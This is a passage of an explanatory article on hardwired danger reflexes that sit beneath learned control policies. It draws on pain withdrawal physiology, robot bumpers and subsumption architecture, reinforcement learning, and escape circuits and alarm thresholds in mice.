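# Hardwired reflex layers beneath learned policies

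## What a hardwired reflex layer is

A hardwired reflex layer is the part of an agent's controller that responds to danger in a way that evolution or an engineer set in advance. The agent, which can be an animal or a machine, does not change this layer by learning. The layer sits beneath a learned policy, a rule acquired from experience for choosing an action in each situation. Physiologists, psychologists and control engineers have all studied such arrangements, mostly separately and with different names for the parts.

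A person who puts a hand on a hot plate pulls it back before deciding to. Nociceptors, nerve endings that respond to damaging heat, send impulses to the spinal cord, which sends a command to the muscles. The review *Facets and mechanisms of adaptive pain behavior* classes such withdrawals as rapid and involuntary. *The Fine Tuning of Pain Thresholds* breaks the movement into stages, each with its own duration: impulses travel up the nerve fibres, enough of them reach the central nervous system to set off the response, and a motor command travels back out. The reflex doesn't need the brain. According to *Neurological examination of Pacific harbor seal (Phoca vitulina richardii) pups*, a land mammal with a complete break in the spinal cord above the nerves of a limb still withdraws that limb from a pinch, although it gives no conscious response.

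A delivery robot might steer by a trained neural network and have a bumper wired to its brakes. When the bumper touches something, the wheels stop, whatever the network is commanding. *Automated Guided Vehicle Bumper Test Method Development* (Norcross, Bostelman and Falco, 2015) describes the collapsible contact bumper as the original obstacle detector on automated guided vehicles, the driverless carriers that industry has used since 1953. The American safety standard for these vehicles requires contact to stop the vehicle within the distance the bumper can collapse, so its body never reaches the obstacle.

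### Trigger, response and arbitration

Both cases involve a trigger, a response and arbitration. The trigger is the condition that activates the reflex layer, which is enough nociceptor activity for the hand and a closed switch for the bumper. The response is what the layer then does, which is to bend the arm or stop the wheels. Arbitration is the rule for how much each layer determines the action taken. For the bumper, the brake always takes priority over the network. For the hand, arbitration depends mostly on timing, because the spinal command usually reaches the muscles before a deliberate one has formed. An override occurs when the reflex layer changes or replaces the action the learned policy chose.

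It helps to consider these parts separately, because one can fail while the others work. Norcross and colleagues drove a polycarbonate bumper into test cylinders at various angles. Its forward-facing switch did not detect collisions at more than about 30 degrees from straight on, and in side impacts near the bumper's base the switch stayed open for almost 250 mm of travel after first contact. Nothing was wrong with the brakes or the rule giving them priority, but the vehicle would have kept going because the switch had not triggered them.

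"Hardwired" describes how a layer relates to the learner above it more than what the layer consists of. The agent's own learning neither produces the layer nor adjusts it. In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025) simulated agents with a built-in tendency to withdraw from pain. They obtained the withdrawal moves by training a controller beforehand, on punishments alone, as a stand-in for evolution. The moves were learned, but not by the agent that later used them. Similarly, a neural network with frozen weights can serve as a reflex layer, but a simple circuit whose settings the agent gradually adjusts cannot.

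### What "beneath" means

Diagrams of layered controllers usually put the motors at the bottom, so a layer "beneath" the learned policy is one nearer the motors, and usually a simpler one. The word doesn't imply that either layer has the final say. In subsumption, a well-known way of building robots in layers, the higher layers can suppress the lower ones.

iRobot's Create 3, a small teaching robot, is an example of a robot with a reflex layer. *Reflexes*, part of its documentation, lists the robot's automatic behaviours with the trigger and response for each. If the robot detects a cliff, it moves away until it is clear. If a wheel drops, it drives the other wheel to get back to a flat surface. These behaviours temporarily override any command from the user, and they would override a command from a trained network in the same way. However, a single setting turns all of them off. KIPR's *Professional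 Development Workshop* (2024), a set of slides for robotics-contest teams, instructs teams to turn them off, along with the robot's other safety features. iRobot's *Create® 3 Safety Overrides* explains that the robot temporarily restores those other features whenever it carries out one of its built-in autonomous behaviours.

The reflexes stay in the layer next to the motors, and a setting in a configuration file determines whether they override the learned policy. Arbitration need not be all-or-nothing. In some models of animal behaviour, a number from 0 to 1 called the Pavlovian weight sets how strongly the fixed response counts relative to what the animal has learned. Many engineered safety filters leave the learned action unchanged unless it would lead to danger.

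### Reflexes, Pavlovian responses and instrumental actions

Speed and lack of thought are poor guides to whether a movement is hardwired. In everyday speech, people call almost any quick movement a reflex, including an experienced driver's braking, but the driver had to learn that movement and could learn a different one in a car with different pedals.

A reflex in the strict sense is an unlearned response to a stimulus that is itself harmful, such as pulling a hand away from heat. Neither the movement nor its trigger depends on the individual's experience.

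A Pavlovian response also has a fixed form, but learning can give it new triggers. Suppose a buzzer sounds each time just before the plate heats up. After enough pairings, the hand draws back at the buzzer. *A global framework for a systemic view of brain modeling* (Alexandre, 2021) sets out the standard terms. The heat is an unconditional stimulus, and withdrawal from it is an unconditional response. The buzzer is neutral at first and becomes a conditional stimulus once the person has learned that it predicts the heat, though the withdrawal it then triggers is a product of evolution.

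An instrumental action is one the agent has learned from its consequences. Alexandre cites Thorndike's law of effect, which states that a response becomes more frequent when good results follow it and less frequent when bad ones do. A response also becomes more frequent if it removes or prevents something bad. Someone who discovers that a switch on the wall keeps the plate cold will reach for the switch when the buzzer sounds, and no reflex takes that form. The driver's braking is also an instrumental action. Psychologists call it a habit because it is so well practised that the situation alone sets it off.

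People often confuse Pavlovian and instrumental behaviour because both involve learning and the resulting movements can look identical. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, distinguish them by how the action comes about, not by the kind of prediction behind it. A Pavlovian prediction of harm automatically triggers withdrawal or inhibition, whether or not that helps, while an instrumental learner can attach any available action to the same prediction. The prediction behind a Pavlovian response can therefore be sophisticated, even though the response itself is fixed.

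To distinguish a Pavlovian response from an instrumental one, an experimenter has to make the built-in response the wrong one. Mahajan and colleagues did this in virtual reality, with coloured jellyfish and electric shocks. For one colour, touching the jellyfish avoided the shock 80% of the time and pulling the hand back brought the shock 80% of the time. Participants can learn instrumentally to reach out, but the Pavlovian response to a jellyfish that has come to predict pain is still to pull back, however many shocks they receive.

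Strict reflexes and Pavlovian responses both belong to a reflex layer because the response to danger is fixed. Habits do not belong to it, even when they become automatic.

### The learner above

Reinforcement learning, the study of how agents can learn to act from reward and punishment, has precise terms for describing the learned policy. At each moment the agent is in some state *s*, say with its hand over the plate and the buzzer sounding. It takes an action *a*, then receives a reward *R*, a number that is negative for punishments, and enters a new state *s′*. The policy gives the action for each state, or the probability of each action in that state.

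A good policy has to look past the next reward. The state value *V(s)* is the total reward the agent can expect from state *s* onwards if it follows its policy, with each step of delay shrinking a reward by a discount factor γ a little below 1. The action value *Q(s,a)* is the same total on the condition that the agent takes action *a* first:

*Q(s,a)* = expected value of *R*₁ + γ*R*₂ + γ²*R*₃ + …

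With action values to hand, choosing is easy, because the agent mostly takes whichever action has the highest *Q*. The hard part is learning them. An agent could wait to see everything that follows a choice and compare the total with its forecast, but as Dolan and Dayan point out, waiting for the whole of the long run is usually impossible. The standard trick is to let the forecast at the next state stand in for all the rewards still to come. This gives the prediction error:

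δ = *R* + γ*V(s′)* − *V(s)*

If δ is negative, the outcome was worse than predicted, and the agent lowers *V(s)* by the size of the error times the learning rate α. It updates action values the same way.

An agent learning action values has to estimate the value of the next state, and it can do so in two ways. On-policy learning, such as SARSA, uses the action the agent actually takes next. Off-policy learning, such as Q-learning, uses the best action available there, whether or not the agent takes it. For example, a cook reaching across a hot stove may sometimes touch a burner. An on-policy estimate of the value of standing at the stove includes the burns the cook will suffer, while an off-policy estimate assumes the cook reaches faultlessly from the next step on. The distinction matters once a reflex layer starts replacing actions, because the agent's experience then comes from the policy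 and the reflex layer together.

### Why fix a response in advance

The usual argument for giving a layer that learns nothing to an agent that could learn everything starts from the fact that ordinary reinforcement learning adds rewards and penalties into a single total. In the grid worlds of Mahajan and colleagues, a painful square subtracts 0.1 and the goal adds 1, so ten painful squares and one goal cancel out, ignoring discounting. This is harmless in a simulation, but an animal may accumulate injuries that no later meal can repair, or die before it reaches any reward. Mahajan and colleagues therefore argue that later gains do not always justify early losses, and that exploration has to be safe from the start.

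Learning to avoid pain is also slow. The agents have a learning rate of 0.1 and begin with all values at zero. The first step onto a painful square produces an error of −0.1 and moves the estimate for that step to −0.01, a tenth of the true penalty. If no other significant reward or penalty follows the step, the agent has to take it seven times before its estimate reaches even half the penalty. A higher learning rate would shorten this but make the agent overreact to chance events. At any learning rate, the agent has to be hurt at least once to learn, whereas a reflex to heat works the first time it touches a hot plate.

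Speed is another reason. Henrich, Frahm and Andersen (2020), in *Spinal spatial integration of nociception and its functional role*, stimulated the soles of fifteen volunteers electrically and measured the withdrawal reflex between 60 and 180 milliseconds after the stimulus. The reflex to pain may come towards the early end of that range. *Investigations into an overlooked early component of painful nociceptive withdrawal reflex responses* reports many leg responses earlier than about 90 milliseconds that came with just as much pain as later ones, though researchers have commonly discarded such early responses as reactions to touch rather than pain. A short local pathway helps make the reflex fast, and engineers have copied it. City University of Hong Kong's *Prof. YU Xinge’s Research Team Develops Neuromorphic Robotic e-skin* (2025) describes an artificial skin for robots in which intense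 or persistent pressure triggers a protective movement without central processing.

Dolan and Dayan treat Pavlovian responses as a prior specified by evolution, a built-in guess about what to do that spares the animal the computation flexible learning requires. How well this guess works depends on how closely the dangers the agent now faces match the ones that shaped it.

These arguments apply in full only to a strict reflex, which has its trigger from the outset. A Pavlovian response to a new cue has a built-in form, but the agent has to learn from a bad experience what the cue means. In the simulated agents, all learned values, including fear, start at zero, so the agents do not avoid the first painful square they reach. A response that still has to learn its trigger therefore cannot protect an agent from a danger that is fatal on the first encounter.

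Safe exploration also may not require a separate layer. Mahajan and colleagues concede that a purely instrumental learner with heightened sensitivity to punishment might behave in much the same way, and they do not argue that the separate fear system is necessary. Another option is to start the learner with pessimistic values for anything that looks dangerous. I think these alternatives differ from a reflex layer mainly in what happens later.

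Experience can overwrite a pessimistic starting value, and a large enough reward can outweigh even a heavily weighted punishment. Mahajan and colleagues consider it an advantage that the separate fear system keeps a record of punishment that greater rewards cannot erase. An agent with such a record stays cautious around a real danger after several lucky escapes, but it also avoids a large reward that it can only reach by enduring a little pain.

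## Fixed layers in behaviour-based robots, from subsumption onward

Most mobile robots of the early 1980s sensed their surroundings, built a model of them, planned a route and then carried out the plan. If something moved during planning, the plan could be out of date before the robot acted on it. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, instead split the controller into layers of behaviour. Each layer connects sensors to motors, and the lowest one can run a robot by itself.

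Brooks listed eight levels of competence, numbered 0 to 7. A robot at level 0 avoids contact with objects. At level 1 it also wanders, and at level 2 it heads for distant places that look reachable. The higher levels, such as building maps and reasoning about objects, were still plans. The engineer builds and debugs level 0 first and never alters it afterwards. Each new layer can read the data passing through the layers below and replace some of it, while those layers keep running. Brooks called this a subsumption architecture because higher layers can subsume the roles of lower ones.

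### Modules and wires

Each layer consists of small modules joined by wires. Each module is a finite-state machine, a simple program that is in one of a few named states and changes state when a message arrives or a timer runs out. None of Brooks's modules needed more than sixteen states. The modules share no memory and do not acknowledge messages, so a message is lost if another arrives on the same wire before the module reads it.

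One layer can act on another by suppression or by inhibition. In suppression, a wire from the higher layer joins the input of a lower module, and a message on that wire replaces the module's usual input for a set time. In inhibition, the wire joins a module's output, and a message on it blocks that output for a set time without replacing it. At level 2, for example, Brooks used inhibition to stop the robot wandering off while it took pictures.

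In the 1986 design, one message could hold a wire for a long period. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), Brooks describes a later version in which a message holds the wire for only two ticks of the robot's clock, or about 0.08 seconds on most of his robots. A higher layer has to keep sending messages to stay in control. If it crashes or otherwise stops sending them, the lower layer takes over again almost at once, but this doesn't help when the higher layer keeps sending bad commands.

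### One encounter with an obstacle

Brooks's first robot, Allen, was about 17 inches across and had a ring of twelve sonar sensors. Suppose only level 0 is running and a person walks towards Allen.

The Sonar module discards invalid readings and turns the rest into a map of obstacles around the robot. The Feelforce module treats every detected object as if it were pushing the robot away, with a force that falls with the square of the distance. Leaving out a constant, the total is:

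*F* = −Σ *u*ᵢ / *d*ᵢ²

Here *d*ᵢ is the distance to object *i* and *u*ᵢ is the direction towards it. When the person halves the distance to the robot, their push becomes four times as strong. The pushes from two walls at equal distances on either side cancel out.

The Runaway module monitors this total and, once it becomes significant, sends a command to the Turn module. Turn rotates the robot on the spot and passes the command to the Forward module, which drives the robot away. Turn ignores all new commands until that movement ends, so Runaway cannot correct the course if a second person steps into the robot's path.

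A separate module, Collide, covers this case. If the same map shows anything directly ahead, Collide sends a halt message to Forward, which stops the wheels. Collide has no information about whether the robot is moving, but a halt message has no effect on a stationary robot. Once the robot is idle, Forward resets Turn, and the cycle can start again with a new map.

Allen spent a few hours in a laboratory and a machine room without hitting anything, although Brooks adds that the moving obstacles were deliberately slow. He expected that a fast enough object or a very cluttered room could still cause a collision. Two people could herd the robot through doors and between rows of disk drives.

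### Which layer wins

In Brooks's subsumption design, a higher layer takes precedence wherever he connected it to a lower one, although people often describe collision avoidance, the bottom layer, as having the highest priority. At level 1, the Wander module picks a new heading about every ten seconds. The Avoid module adds that heading to the force from Feelforce and sends the result to Turn, where it suppresses the command from Runaway. Allen still steers around obstacles because Avoid includes the level 0 force in its sum, even though Runaway no longer controls the wheels.

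The halt reflex operates unchanged under the new layer, as Brooks notes, because no higher module has a wire to the connection between Collide and Forward. Only Brooks's placement of the wires protects the reflex. The architecture would let an engineer add a wire that suppressed the halt messages too.

If a trained network replaced Wander, where it was connected would determine which reflexes still worked. If the network sent its headings through Avoid, Avoid would still adjust them to steer the robot away from nearby objects. If an engineer connected the network directly to Turn, its commands would replace Runaway's escape commands for as long as it kept sending them. The robot would still brake for an object directly ahead, but it would no longer move away from a person approaching from the side.

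A danger reflex that always takes priority, like a bumper wired to the brakes, therefore follows a different precedence rule from the one Brooks used between Avoid and Runaway. *Subsumption and fuzzy-logic, experiments in behavior-based control of mobile robots* explicitly presents a reversed order of priority between layers as a modification of subsumption.

A single robot can use both rules. Brooks's group built two toy cars, Tom and Jerry, whose top layer chased moving objects and suppressed the wandering behaviour. The bottom layer stopped each car before it hit the object it was chasing. The whole program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates, so a useful danger reflex needs very little computing power.

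### What happened as the layers multiplied

Subsumption robots were soon moving around laboratories much faster than robots that stopped to plan. The most ambitious was Herbert, which searched an office for soda cans and collected them. But in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, Gat found no record of Herbert ever completing the whole task without a fault, and said no later subsumption robot had matched its abilities. He suspected that the architecture had reached the limit of its capabilities because it lacked a good way to manage complexity.

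Gat quotes a 1991 critique by Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, who had tried subsumption. They complained mainly that upper layers interfere with the internal workings of lower ones, so engineers cannot design the layers independently. Allen's Avoid module, for example, takes its force from one level 0 module and replaces the input of another. If an engineer changes how strongly distant objects push, Avoid steers differently, and so does every layer that steers through it. Hartley and Pipitone also objected to the order of precedence: "Sometimes the low level should override higher levels."

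Two robots from around 1990, Tooth and Rocky III, kept the layers, but their higher layers gave the lower ones input or advice instead of replacing their results. Both robots found small objects and brought them back to a beacon in dozens of trials without a failure, though Gat acknowledges that Herbert had the harder job. Giving Tooth or Rocky III a new task required rewriting the control program, which was a serious limitation.

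At least three research groups then arrived at a similar answer more or less independently. They put a planner back into the robot, but kept it away from the motors. Gat calls the three parts of this design the controller, the sequencer and the deliberator:

- The controller runs fast loops between sensors and motors and stores almost nothing.
- The sequencer chooses which of those loops should run, using a memory of what has happened so far.
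- The deliberator does the slow work, such as planning a route, while the other two carry on.

Gat makes this division because stored information goes out of date. A plan is a set of predictions about the world, and a robot that follows it blindly gets into trouble when a prediction fails. The controller avoids this by relying on current sensor readings, but those can also be wrong. For example, a sonar pulse can bounce off a smooth wall at an angle and never return, which makes the wall seem to disappear.

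Gat describes a robot, Alfred, whose controller ran a safety routine at all times. An obstacle in an outer zone slowed the robot, and one in an inner zone stopped it. If the robot hit something while moving forward, it backed up for a few seconds. A single reading was enough to slow Alfred down, but it needed a series of clear readings to speed up again. This caution made up for some of the missing sonar echoes. When a wall seemed to disappear, a simple wall-following program would turn towards the gap and keep going until the safety routine stopped the robot.

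The safety routine controlled speed and left most of the steering to other parts. If an obstacle was directly ahead, the controller had no basis for choosing left or right, so the sequencer chose. Alfred was the only robot to finish a coffee-delivery event in a maze at a 1993 contest. That success depended on its navigation as much as its reflexes, so we can't tell from it how much the safety routine contributed. It does show that a protective layer can run under a planner without preventing useful work.

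### Layers in vertebrate brains

Neurologists had proposed layered control a century before Brooks. *Layered Control Architectures in Robots and Vertebrates* (Prescott, Redgrave and Gurney, 1999) traces the idea to John Hughlings Jackson, who argued in 1884 that higher centres of the nervous system suppress lower ones without replacing them. On this view, damage to a higher centre should leave the lower ones working.

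Experiments on animals largely support this. A cat or rat without its cerebral cortex still searches for food and fights or escapes when attacked, though clumsily. Without most of its forebrain, it can still stand, walk and groom, but it cannot combine these actions into complete behaviours. With only the hindbrain and spinal cord left, it cannot stand unaided, but it can still make most of the movements that make up these actions.

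Prescott and colleagues find the same pattern in the rat's defences. The spinal cord withdraws a paw from heat, and the hindbrain triggers a startle at a sudden noise. The midbrain organises freezing, flight and fighting. Above these, the amygdala in the forebrain learns which neutral events predict harm and can then set off the lower responses.

Some of the connections between these levels resemble Brooks's wires. When a rat learns to freeze at a tone that precedes shocks, the tone replaces the natural trigger, much as a suppressing message replaces a module's usual input. Higher levels can also block lower ones. Prescott and colleagues describe work by Joseph LeDoux in which rats learned to fear a tone, then stopped reacting to it over several weeks without shocks. After damage to the frontal cortex, the fear returned at full strength on the first trial. Apparently the association had survived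 and the frontal cortex had been blocking the response.

In the brain, fear strengthens the startle reflex without replacing its trigger or its movement. Brooks's two operations do not directly provide this kind of control, but an engineer could imitate it by letting a higher layer adjust the strength of a lower layer's response.

The two designs differ more in their history than in their structure. Brooks finished each layer before adding the next, while evolution has considerably reorganised old parts of the brain. The main divisions of the vertebrate brain are at least 400 million years old and already appear in the earliest fossils of jawless fish, so it is hard to show that they arose one layer at a time. Brooks called his evolutionary analogy crude.

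Prescott and colleagues see a more important gap in how subsumption settles conflicts between behaviours. Fixed wires between layers work well when one behaviour should always give way to another, but an animal's priorities change with hunger, danger and opportunity. Every behaviour could instead inhibit every other, but *n* behaviours would then need *n*(*n* − 1) connections, which is 90 for ten behaviours and 20 more for an eleventh. A central switch needs only two connections per behaviour, one in and one out, so ten behaviours need 20 and an eleventh adds two.

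They argue that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, act as this switch. Different parts of the brain send them competing bids for control of the muscles. The output of the basal ganglia normally blocks movement, and the winning bid lifts this block for one action while the others stay blocked. A danger response can win even with a weak trigger if its bids carry enough weight, and learning can adjust the weights.

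Damage to this system has roughly the effects their theory predicts. When researchers blocked the output of the basal ganglia to a midbrain area that directs a rat's head, the rat could still find and bite an object moving among its whiskers, but it could not stop itself turning towards every touch. In other rats, researchers cut off the supply of dopamine that the basal ganglia need to release the brake. These rats made no spontaneous movements for about a day. They later recovered the ability to walk and eat, but sometimes got stuck in a corner, repeating the same steps. Prescott and colleagues compare this to a robot caught in a corner, turning left and right by reflex.

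The proposal reintroduces a central control module, which Brooks had deliberately left out because he held that a mobile robot doesn't need one. It also changes what "fixed" means for a danger response, since the movement can be innate while its priority depends on experience. The spinal withdrawal reflex may be an exception, because the veto that Prescott and colleagues describe applies to systems in the midbrain and forebrain.

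### Robots that learned above built-in reflexes

Brooks expected learning to have a place in his designs. In *A Robot that Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network*, he describes an animal's built-in expertise as a structure within which it might learn more specialised skills. The badly calibrated sonar on Allen, an earlier robot, made it overshoot into places where Runaway reacted. Brooks thought the robot might start learning by using those reactions to adjust its own settings.

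In 1990, Pattie Maes and Brooks had the six-legged robot Genghis learn to coordinate its legs without falling down. The engineers supplied the leg movements, and the robot learned when to use each one.

Mahadevan and Connell (1991) did roughly the opposite with OBELIX, a wheeled robot that pushed boxes. They fixed when each behaviour could run and which took priority, and had the robot learn the actions. It had separate behaviours for getting free when stuck, pushing a box and finding one, in that order of priority. The robot's sensors produced 18 yes-or-no readings, which allow 262,144 combinations, and for each combination it had to choose between going forward and four kinds of turn.

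OBELIX learned these choices by Q-learning, with a separate reward for each behaviour. The pushing behaviour, for example, gained 1 point for each step of continued pushing and lost 3 when the robot lost contact with the box. Mahadevan and Connell compared this robot with one that learned the whole task as a single behaviour. They ran each for 2,000 steps, using two different methods of applying experience from one situation to similar ones:

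| Method of generalising | Steps spent pushing, single behaviour | Steps spent pushing, three behaviours |
|---|---:|---:|
| Grouping similar situations statistically | 35 | 72 |
| Counting differences between sensor readings | 27 | 65 |

Dividing the task at least doubled the time spent pushing, although 72 steps is still less than 4% of the run. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Robotics by Exploiting the Subsumption Architecture*, Mahadevan and Connell attribute the low figures partly to the difficulty of detecting boxes by sonar. The comparison changed the rewards as well as the structure of the controller. The single learner received a reward only when it pushed a box, while the divided one received feedback on all three parts of the job. Mahadevan and Connell also cite infrequent rewards as a reason robots learn slowly. The fixed priorities may therefore have helped mainly by allowing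 each behaviour to be rewarded separately.

The behaviour for getting free looks like a danger reflex because it has a fixed trigger and always takes priority. But its response was learned, whereas a Pavlovian response is fixed and its trigger is learned. Random movement soon frees a stuck robot, which left little room for learning to improve the behaviour. A robot acting at random was good at getting free, though it was much worse at finding and pushing boxes than one that had learned.

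José del R. Millán's robots of 1996 and 1997, described in *Robot Navigation* (Millán, 2002), used fixed reflexes as a starting point for learning. When a robot met a situation too different from anything it had learned, it used a built-in reflex to choose an action. It then added a unit to its neural network that linked similar situations to that action. Reinforcement learning later adjusted this new rule, while the reflex stayed the same.

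This made the robots usable from the start, and after a few minutes of learning they could navigate moderately complex offices efficiently. They even learned to avoid collisions where their sensors could not detect the obstacle, which a reflex driven by those sensors could not do. Unlike a bumper, however, the reflex acted only when the robot had no relevant experience, so it handled fewer situations as the network grew. If the network learned a dangerous response to a familiar situation, the reflex would not override it.

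A learned policy that starts from a fixed controller can also inherit its faults. Millán describes a 1998 experiment by Noel Sharkey in which a neural network learned to approach targets and avoid obstacles by copying a hand-written controller. The network outperformed the controller but inherited some of its limitations. Reinforcement learning can overcome these limitations because the robot can try actions the controller never would. Distributed adaptive control, another design from the 1990s, used reflexes to teach a robot which sensations come before a collision.

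*Live reinforcement learning for mobile robots* describes a later robot that learned to navigate while reflexes responded to its sensors. The reflexes helped it return to a safe state after a mistake, so it could train for longer without a person watching.

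## Triggers and responses: what sets a danger reflex off and what it does

A danger reflex needs a threshold, the signal strength at which it responds, because most dangers come in degrees. A plate can be warm or scalding, and a shadow overhead can come from a cloud or a hawk.

A stimulus must be well above the pain threshold before the human arm withdraws from it. *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes* (Babayeva, Rustler and Hoffmann, 2026) bases a robot's reflex on an experiment in which Serrao and colleagues applied stimuli at one to four times each volunteer's pain threshold. At the two lower levels, the arm did not measurably move. The elbow bent by about 2.3 degrees at three times the threshold and about 6.5 degrees at four times.

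The reflex excites the muscles that bend the limb and inhibits the ones that straighten it. Its form depends on the strength and location of the stimulus and on the person's posture, and the elbow and shoulder move even when only the hand is hurt. The movement can therefore vary from one occasion to the next, while the rule that links it to stimulus and posture stays fixed.

### Escape from a looming shadow

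Withdrawal starts only after something touches the body, but many animals also react to a dark shape that grows quickly, as an approaching predator appears to. *Exploring the Structure of Human Defensive Responses from Judgments of Threat Scenarios* (Harrison, Ahn and Adolphs, 2015) notes that a black circle expanding on the ceiling is enough to make a rodent freeze or flee. This trigger needs no learning. According to the review *Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour* (Evans, Stempel and colleagues, 2019), such shapes produce defensive reactions even in human infants.

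In mice, the eye sends the signal to the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain that combines information about threats. The colliculus connects directly to the periaqueductal gray, the midbrain region that starts the escape.

Dominic Evans, Tiago Branco and colleagues examined this connection in a 2018 paper in *Nature*. They showed mice fast-approaching shadows that mimicked a bird of prey, varying the stimuli to make escape more or less likely, while recording neurons with head-mounted microscopes and fine electrode probes. *Fright and flight* (2018), from Branco's institute in London, the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, summarises the results. The colliculus estimates the level of threat, but its connection to the periaqueductal gray is so weak and unreliable that it usually fails to transmit the signal. Only a high, sustained threat produces enough activity to get through and make the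 mouse run. The team confirmed the connection's role by inactivating it specifically.

The connection turns a graded signal into a yes-or-no decision to flee, but mice still flee more vigorously when the threat is more conspicuous.

Later work from the same laboratory showed how far the threshold can move. Stempel, Evans and colleagues (2024, *Tonically active GABAergic neurons in the dorsal periaqueductal gray control instinctive escape*) used light to control inhibitory neurons that fire steadily and hold back the neurons that start an escape. Switching the inhibitory neurons on as the threat appeared cut the probability of escape from 0.88 to 0.13. Switching them off during a faint, weakly threatening stimulus raised it from 0.28 to 0.78. Switching them on just before the threat and stopping as it appeared made no difference.

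Inhibition from elsewhere in the brain has a similar effect. In *Flexible inhibitory control of visually evoked defensive behavior*, suppressing inhibitory neurons in the ventral lateral geniculate nucleus, a visual area, raised the rate of escape in response to a faint looming spot from 37% to 82%.

*Primed to fire* (2026), also from the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, reports that escape neurons need thousands of times less input to fire than cells in other brain areas. Some fired at a threat even when the mouse stayed where it was, and whether it ran depended on how many fired. The threshold for escape therefore doesn't depend on a single weak connection. Signals also have more effect when they arrive in rapid bursts or from many neurons at once, according to the centre's *It's not the wiring that matters. It's the rhythm* (2026). Branco's team doesn't yet know how many escape neurons have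 to fire to make the mouse run, or what sets that number, but they suspect that hunger and the animal's surroundings can change it quickly.

### Where to set the alarm

A detector can respond to something harmless (a false alarm) or fail to respond to a real danger (a miss). Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, so the best setting depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

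Let *p* be the probability that danger is present, given what the animal has sensed, and suppose that responding always prevents the harm. Let *C*_false be the extra cost of responding when there is no danger, and *C*_miss the extra cost of not responding when there is. Responding is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, and not responding is a mistake with probability *p*. The animal should respond when:

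*p* × *C*_miss > (1 − *p*) × *C*_false

Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p* > *C*_false / (*C*_false + *C*_miss)

If missing a predator does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, an animal should run from any noise that has more than a 1% chance of being a predator. For noises right at that threshold, 99 alarms in 100 are false, even though the animal could not do better with the information it has.

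In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) uses this reasoning to explain why anxiety, pain, vomiting and other protective responses so often seem excessive. People put up with a smoke detector that reacts to burnt toast because a missed fire would be far worse. In his example, fleeing burns 100 calories and a lion attack does harm equal to losing 10,000. He divides the first figure by the second and again gets 1%. The formulas agree because the animal burns calories by running even when the lion is real. A miss is therefore 9,900 calories worse than a successful escape, and 100 to 9,900 is the same ratio as 1 to 99.

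Nesse's conclusion that 99% of responses will be false alarms is true only of noises right at the threshold, because the animal also runs from noises that are much more likely to come from a lion. If half its alarms were set off by noises with a 1% chance of coming from a lion and half by noises with a 50% chance, about 75% would be false.

The 1% threshold also applies only if running always saves the animal. If running works half the time, it prevents half as much harm for the same 100 calories, and the threshold doubles to 2%. If it works one time in ten, the threshold is 10%. The calculation also gives every sprint the same weight, but losing 100 calories on the tenth sprint of the day may hurt a hungry animal more than losing them on the first. Real animals have more than two options, too. They often freeze when they notice a threat, which gives them time to find out more before deciding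 whether to run.

More information can greatly reduce an animal's losses. Suppose an animal hears 1,000 rustles, ten of them made by predators. If it can't tell them apart, it loses 100,000 calories whether it runs from all of them or ignores them all. Now suppose only 100 of the rustles are loud, including all ten made by predators. If the animal runs only from the loud ones, it loses 10,000 calories. Its false alarms fall from 990 to 90 without it missing any predators.

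Neurons and pressure sensors measure the strength of a signal rather than *p*, and what that strength implies about *p* depends on how common danger is. If predators cause one rustle in 1,000, *p* reaches the 1% threshold only when the sound is about ten times as likely to occur if the source is a predator as if it is harmless. If predators cause one rustle in 100, a sound that is equally likely from either source is enough to reach the threshold.

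A weaker signal should be enough to trigger a response when predators are common, as Evans and colleagues point out, and a stronger one should be needed when most disturbances are harmless. *Honeybee communication during collective defence is shaped by predation* describes a model colony that learns when to sting. As false alarms became more frequent during learning, the bees' initial probability of stinging fell, while the maximum it reached stayed similar.

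### Two species with different thresholds

A reflex layer with a fixed signal threshold has a built-in estimate of drawbacks and risks. Evolution can change this estimate, and a comparison of two closely related deer mouse species shows where in the brain such a change can occur. *Peromyscus maniculatus* lives in dense vegetation and *Peromyscus polionotus* in open fields. In *The neural basis of species-specific defensive behaviour in Peromyscus mice*, Baier, Reinhard and colleagues (2025) showed mice of each species a dark disc that expanded five times overhead. Higher contrast between the disc and its background made the threat stronger.

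| Contrast of the disc | *P. maniculatus* that escaped | *P. polionotus* that escaped |
|---|---:|---:|
| 32% | 10 of 27 | 12 of 41 |
| 72% | 24 of 25 | 6 of 28 |
| 100% | 25 of 27 | 22 of 32 |

Most of the mice that did not run froze. Baier and colleagues estimate that *P. maniculatus* switches from freezing to escape at about half the threat intensity that *P. polionotus* needs. Neurons in the upper layers of the colliculus were equally sensitive to contrast in both species, so eyesight doesn't seem to explain the difference. The species differed further along the path, where activating the dorsal periaqueductal gray tended to make *P. maniculatus* speed up and *P. polionotus* slow down. When the researchers inhibited this region in *P. maniculatus*, it escaped as late as *P. polionotus*.

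A running mouse is easy to see in an open field, so running may protect it less there than in thick grass. The calculation above then implies that its threshold should be higher. The results fit this explanation but can't confirm it, since the experiment compared only two species and did not measure how many mice of either kind survive by running. Baier and colleagues present natural selection as a possibility.

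### Freezing, fleeing and fighting

In 1970, the psychologist Robert Bolles named animals' reflexive responses to danger "species-specific defence reactions". He argued that because learning by trial and error with a predator is so dangerous, each species is born with a small set of these reactions, mainly freezing, fleeing and fighting, and a frightened animal does little else.

An animal's reaction to danger depends on its situation. A rat facing a serious threat flees if it has a way out. Harrison and colleagues explain that it otherwise freezes, makes a threatening display or attacks, depending partly on how close the threat is. Rodents can learn within seconds that a shelter exists, and this is enough to change their reaction from freezing to flight. A crayfish near food tends to freeze at a looming shape, because its usual escape, a tail flip, would carry it away from the meal.

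The brain has partly separate circuits for these reactions. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli*, traced escape and freezing to two groups of neurons in the mouse colliculus with different onward connections. Further along, the periaqueductal gray consists of columns that produce different defences. Henderson, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Brain sites involved in endogenous analgesia*, review experiments in which researchers stimulated these columns in rats:

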